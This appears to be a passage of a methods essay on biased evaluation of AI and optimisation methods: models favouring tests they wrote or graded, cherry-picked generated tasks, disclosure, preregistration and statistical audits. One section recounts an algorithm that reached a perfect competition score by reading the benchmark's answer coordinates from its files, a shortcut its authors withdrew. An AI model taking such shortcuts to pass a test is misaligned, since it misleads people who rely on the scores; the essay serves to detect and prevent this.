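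Much of this advantage came from the grading. The researchers compared each model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. When the models both wrote and graded the tests, each ranked between 0.26 and 0.55 places higher on its own. When an independent program graded them, the advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 places.

The prompts asked for varied texts, but each model's texts still resembled one another. The researchers kept the 50 most varied of 200 texts for each language and graded with the independent program. Compared with a random 50, the varied texts reduced Gemini's advantage from 0.21 to 0.17 of a rank and GPT-4.1's from 0.24 to 0.20, and turned Claude's small advantage into a small disadvantage. Selecting for variety therefore reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

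Xu and colleagues also tested open-ended requests. They describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still placed itself about 0.2 of a rank higher in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba.

Errors in the answer key are another source of bias. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with those on human-written tests. On their own tests, models gained an average of about 10% of a typical model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. When a model supplied only the answers to questions written by people, the gains were almost as large, at 9% and 5%. A model that gets an answer wrong while writing the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, so its wrong answer counts as correct. Checking the answers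 independently therefore protects against this bias as well as against errors.

The bias can also work against the model that wrote the questions. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), which tests knowledge of public policy, GPT-4o did 7% better on questions it had written, but Claude did 15% worse on the questions it had written. The ranking of models on GPT-4o's questions alone had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking on questions from several models.

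Other studies found little bias. In one, von Arx and colleagues built a set of 40 web-application tasks with GPT-5 and three other models, and a second set with Gemini 3 Pro and three different models. The two sets ranked models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93 for programs that worked and 0.91 for programs that were also secure. They then used six models that had helped to build neither set to estimate how scores on one should translate to the other. Models that had helped to build a set did not score systematically higher on it than this estimate predicted.

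A likely reason is that the scores came from running the programs rather than from a model's opinion or answer key. The high correlations alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 14 models ranged from very weak to very strong. If one model rose from sixth place to first and the others kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.93. The comparison with the six neutral models is more informative, though it could miss a small bias.

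*BenchBench* (2026), in which models design tests and answer one another's, found that the advantage on tests from a model's own family was usually modest. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, generated the conversations once with GPT-5.5 and again with Opus 4.7. The bias mainly affected the model that wrote them. The other models' ranks barely changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, though it wrote neither set.

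The models in these studies wrote tasks without optimizing for a larger lead over a rival. A loop that keeps the tasks with the largest margins would probably amplify any advantage a model has on its own tasks. If the target method wrote the tasks, researchers can check for this advantage by having a model outside the comparison write a second set and scoring every method on both sets.

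## What to disclose and how to check a claim

A table of final scores looks the same whether the researchers drew the tasks at random or searched for favourable ones. Readers can tell the difference only if the researchers explain how they got the tasks, or if someone reruns the methods on other tasks.

### What a report on searched tasks should state

| What to state | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
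| The objective of the search and the full prompts | Whether the loop rewarded a lead for one method or something neutral, such as difficulty |
| Who chose the rivals, which versions they ran, and how much tuning each method got | Whether the lead could come from a weak or badly configured rival |
| How many tasks the actor wrote, and how many the researchers rejected as invalid, scored and dropped | How large a margin selection alone could produce |
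| The random seeds and the number of runs per task | Whether others can reproduce the scores, and how much luck they contain |
| The version of the task generator, including any language model and its settings | Whether new tasks would come from the same source |
| When the researchers fixed each rule, and which scores they had seen by then | Whether they could have fitted the rules to the results |
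| Which data about a task each method can read | Whether a method solved the task or looked up part of the answer |
| Every method's results on tasks that nobody selected by score | Which method is better on average |

Readers need both the prompts and the search objective because a neutral prompt can be used with a biased rule for keeping tasks, as in Onomura and colleagues' search.

The number of tasks scored can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose a paper reports ten tasks with an average margin of +9.9 points, and margins vary between tasks as in the running example. If the ten are the best of a larger number of independent draws, the average over the whole family that would typically produce this result is:

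| Tasks scored | Average margin over the family |
|---|---|
| 10 | +9.9 |
| 50 | +1.9 |
| 200 | −2.0 |
| 1,000 | −5.5 |

A reader who doesn't know how many tasks the researchers scored can't tell whether the method did much better or clearly worse across all of them than the methods it was compared with. The paper also needs to count the tasks removed as invalid separately from those removed because they didn't favour the method, since "we removed 190 tasks during quality control" could describe either.

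### A model disclosure

An invented study of programs that load parcels into vans could disclose its search like this:

> We chose two rival programs and searched for loading tasks on which our program beats the better of them by the largest margin. Before the search, we tuned all three programs on the same 40 tasks, with 50 trials each. A language model wrote 231 tasks from one prompt, which names no program and appears in full in the appendix. We rejected 31 tasks with missing or contradictory data and ran each program once on the other 200, where our average margin was −1.8 points. The main table shows the ten tasks with the largest margins, which averaged +9.9 points in the search and +6.7 with new random seeds. On 1 March we froze the programs, the scoring rule and version 1.2 of a separate generator, which a colleague who had seen no scores wrote from last year's orders. On 8 March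 another colleague drew the seed for 100 held-out tasks, on which our margin was −2.1 points (95% interval −3.2 to −1.0). The programs can read only the parcels' sizes, weights and values. Our public log lists all 231 tasks, with seeds and scores. Our program does well when one parcel nearly fills the van, but we do not recommend it for ordinary orders.

An outsider would have been a better choice than a colleague to draw the seed, but readers can decide how much that matters because the disclosure identifies who drew it. The study also keeps its useful finding about large parcels.

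### What current guidance asks for

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to justify every benchmark and metric, and doesn't accept use in earlier papers as sufficient justification for a metric. It recommends that they explain how they selected the problems in a benchmark and, if the selection wasn't random, discuss how far the conclusions generalise. They should also repeat experiments, justify the number of repetitions, and sort failures into categories. Anyone who adapts an existing benchmark should report results on both versions where feasible.

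Researchers who honestly answered the question about selecting problems would reveal that they had searched for tasks that favoured their method. But the recommendations on benchmarks and limitations don't mention choosing tasks by the compared methods' scores, how many candidate tasks were dropped, or whether the rival methods got as much tuning as the new one. A researcher might think it enough to say that a language model generated the tasks and the team filtered them for quality and difficulty.

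Baltes and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators hold back some items to keep them out of models' training data. But if researchers hold back items from a suite that a search has already selected, those items will have the same bias as the rest.

Publishing materials doesn't guarantee that others can check a result. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five had results that could be fully reproduced.

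They also criticise papers that list generic limitations without showing how each one applies to the study. "We kept the best 10 of 200 tasks" is far more useful than the generic "Our tasks may not be representative", because a reader can use it to estimate the effect of the selection.

### Researchers who named the risk

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 test questions from 54 existing benchmarks. Users can filter the questions by subject, skill and other labels to build a test for their own application. The paper warns that people could misuse the filters to report only favourable rankings, or to adjust a test until it supports the conclusion they want.

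Its experiments show that rankings vary enough for this to work. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sport. A different model ranked first on a custom test for a legal chatbot than on a general test.

The BenchHub paper recommends that users document their selection criteria, and its software reports what the chosen test contains. But both describe only the test that the user kept, so someone could try dozens of filters and truthfully document the last one. Pairing one of the 64 detailed subjects with one of the three skills already gives 192 possible filters, although some would select few questions.

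A selection method can be misused in this way even if it ignores scores. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, shorten benchmarks without using models' scores, by removing questions that closely resemble others. Their method has several settings, and they tested 2,558 configurations across four benchmarks, or roughly 640 for each. They warn that someone could choose the settings after models have been evaluated to favour a particular one, and advise curators to fix and publish the full configuration before evaluating any models.

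The risk is greater when the method removes more questions. With the mildest setting, the shortened tests ranked 66 models almost as the full benchmarks did, with an average correlation of 0.98. With the most aggressive setting, which left about 11 questions on average, the correlation fell to 0.67. In the least reliable group of configurations, 21% produced a top five with none of the full benchmark's top five models. Kjorvezir and colleagues did not test whether someone could make a chosen model win, but with differences this large, someone would have many opportunities to try.

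### A perfect score that its authors withdrew

In *ARES-LSHADE*, Naeem, Kabir and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition for optimisation algorithms designed with the help of language models. The task was to find the lowest points of 24 functions, each with one or more valleys. The rules allowed an algorithm to learn about a function only by evaluating it at chosen points.

One version of Naeem and colleagues' algorithm succeeded on all 24 functions in small preliminary tests. It read the coordinates of each valley's lowest point from the benchmark's files and started local searches there. On most of the functions, one of these points was at or very near the overall lowest point, so little searching remained. They decided that reading these coordinates broke the rules and removed that step before submitting. The submitted version succeeded in 510 of 744 runs and never solved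 six functions.

They think they were lucky to catch the problem, which they did partly because a perfect score looked suspicious. If the same shortcut had added only one or two wins, they might not have checked. They now want every entry to declare which of the benchmark's data its algorithm reads and how. They acknowledge that their own submission is a borderline case by this standard, because it still reads three descriptions of each function's shape.

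Naeem and colleagues also printed the prompt they used when Claude redesigned part of the algorithm. In it, they name the six hardest functions, ask for more wins on them, and give hints about individual ones, for example that one function's lowest point is near the boundary. The final score came from the same 24 functions. Readers can tell that the redesign targeted functions used in the final score only because the prompt is public. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a competition on those functions, but the score can't show how well the algorithm would do on others.

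The paper is less informative about the roughly thirty design experiments before the final version. Naeem and colleagues plot the progress of these experiments but explain that they made up the individual points for illustration. The loop logged every experiment, and the actual results would have been more useful.

### Preregistration and its limits

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before running a study. A plan for comparing methods would specify the methods and their settings, the source and number of tasks, the metric, the main comparison, and the rules for handling invalid tasks and failed runs. Readers can then see what changed between the plan and the paper, as they can with AINET, a method that was deliberately oversold.

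Researchers can search for tasks freely and then register a plan for the held-out test, since they can't know in advance which tasks the search will produce. Researchers often find out what is worth testing by exploring. Naeem and colleagues, for example, noticed that all 31 runs on one function had finished exactly 5.0 above its lowest value. This suggested that the algorithm was settling in the same local minimum every time, so they redesigned the final stage. They could hardly have planned for that discovery, but they would need to test the redesign on new functions to claim that it helps in general.

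A registered plan doesn't show what the researchers tried before registering it. Suppose the target's average margin varies between task generators with a mean of −2 points and a standard deviation of 4. A researcher privately tries 20 generators, with 100 tasks from each, and registers a study that uses the most favourable one. On average, the target will truly lead by about 5 points on tasks from that generator, so the registered test will probably confirm the lead even on new tasks.

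Preregistering an evaluation removes the part of a method's advantage that came from luck, but the result is still biased if the task generator was chosen because it favours the method. The preregistered plan should therefore describe any earlier trials and justify the choice of generator on grounds other than scores. Readers still have to trust that the list of trials is complete.

Researchers sometimes have to change their plans, for instance because a rival method crashes or a task generator turns out to produce faulty tasks. They can then report the revised analysis alongside as much of the planned one as they can still carry out.

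### An inspector's test for cherry-picking

An independent rerun depends less on the original researchers' honesty. In 2018, Komiyama and Maehara proposed a "post-reporting" test, in which an inspector runs the same methods on randomly drawn datasets and compares the average gain with the published one. The gains are in units of their standard deviation across datasets. With P published datasets and I inspected ones, the test calculates

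Z = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/P + 1/I).

If both sets are random samples from the same population, Z exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. A larger value is evidence that the published datasets were a favourable selection.

In their comparison of logistic regression with boosted trees, the five datasets picked from 66 gave logistic regression an average gain of about 1.25 standard deviations. With five datasets on each side, Z passes 1.645 if the inspector's average gain is at least 1.04 standard deviations lower. The inspector therefore detects the selection whenever the inspector's average is below about 0.21, as it was in nearly all of their trials.

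Very few new tasks may be enough to detect selection. In the running example, the ten best of 200 tasks have an average margin of +9.9 points, while the family average is −2. An inspector who ran three new tasks drawn at random from the family would detect the selection more than 90% of the time.

The test can show that the published tasks were unusually favourable, but not which method is better. If the target were 2 points ahead across the family instead of 2 points behind, publishing its ten best tasks would trigger the test just as often. To find out which method is ahead, the inspector has to compare their averages on the new tasks, and three tasks are far too few for that.

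Komiyama and Maehara also require the reporter to show that the gain exceeds a set minimum, because the inspector could easily miss a small gain produced by selection. In a simulation where the reporter published the best ten of 30 datasets, a minimum of half a standard deviation let the inspector detect the selection more than 90% of the time. If both sides use four times as many datasets, the minimum can be half as large.

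The basic test assumes that gains are independent and normally distributed, with a known standard deviation. If the inspector has to estimate the standard deviation, selection becomes harder to detect. Selected results also tend to vary less than the full set, which makes false claims look more certain. Komiyama and Maehara leave distributions with many extreme values to future work, so the test may be unreliable when a few tasks produce very large gaps, as in the scheduling searches.

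The inspector must also sample from the population that the claim covers. In the example this was easy, because the inspector could use the same 66 datasets as the reporter. With generated tasks, an inspector who used a generator that the search selected would reproduce much of the search's bias and might find nothing wrong. An inspector who tested a different kind of problem could wrongly accuse an honest researcher.

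### An audit of one claim

Suppose a paper states that a new delivery planner beats the strongest of three rivals by an average of 11 points on 20 "diverse, realistic" tasks, with the strongest rival chosen separately for each task. The researchers publish the tasks and the code for all four planners, and mention that a language model generated the tasks. An auditor can start with questions that cost only an email:

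1. Which deliveries does the claim cover?
2. How many tasks did you score, and did the scores affect which ones you kept?
3. Who set up the rivals, and how much tuning did each planner get?
4. What information can each planner read?
5. How did the planners do on tasks that you didn't select?

The researchers reply that the claim covers small courier firms with 20 to 80 stops a day. They scored 400 tasks and kept the 20 that "best showed the planner's strengths". They tuned their own planner on 50 other tasks but ran the rivals with default settings. All the planners received the same addresses and time limits. The researchers have no results on unselected tasks.

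The second answer means that the 11-point margin can't support a claim about courier firms in general, though the claim might still be true. If the researchers kept the scores for all 400 tasks, the auditor can average them without running anything. If the language model saw scores as it worked, only the first batch is free from their influence, because it was written before any feedback. Even that batch could favour the planner if the prompt asked for tasks that suit it.

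If there is no log, the cheapest rerun uses five days drawn at random from a courier firm's records. Running four planners on each takes 20 runs. Suppose margins on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 8 points. The inspector's test then detects selection if the five days average less than

11 − 1.645 × 8 × √(1/20 + 1/5) ≈ +4.4 points.

To judge the claim itself, the auditor draws another 30 days, which takes 120 runs. The standard error is 8/√30, or about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3 points either side of the average. The auditor should decide what each result would mean before running the planners:

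| Average margin on 30 days | 95% interval | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +7 to +13 | Supports the lead and its approximate size |
| +4 | +1 to +7 | Supports a lead, but rules out 11 points |
| −1 | −4 to +2 | Sinks the claim of an 11-point lead |

Different rivals may have won on different days, so the auditor would have to compare the planner with each one separately before calling any of those rivals better.

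If the planner still leads, the last step is to tune the rivals on the same 50 tasks, with the same number of trials, and rerun them on the 30 days. This step comes last because it takes more work. If the lead falls from 10 points to 1, most of it came from unequal tuning. If it stays near 10, the planner does beat these three rivals on this firm's deliveries, and tests on other firms' records would show whether the claim holds more widely.
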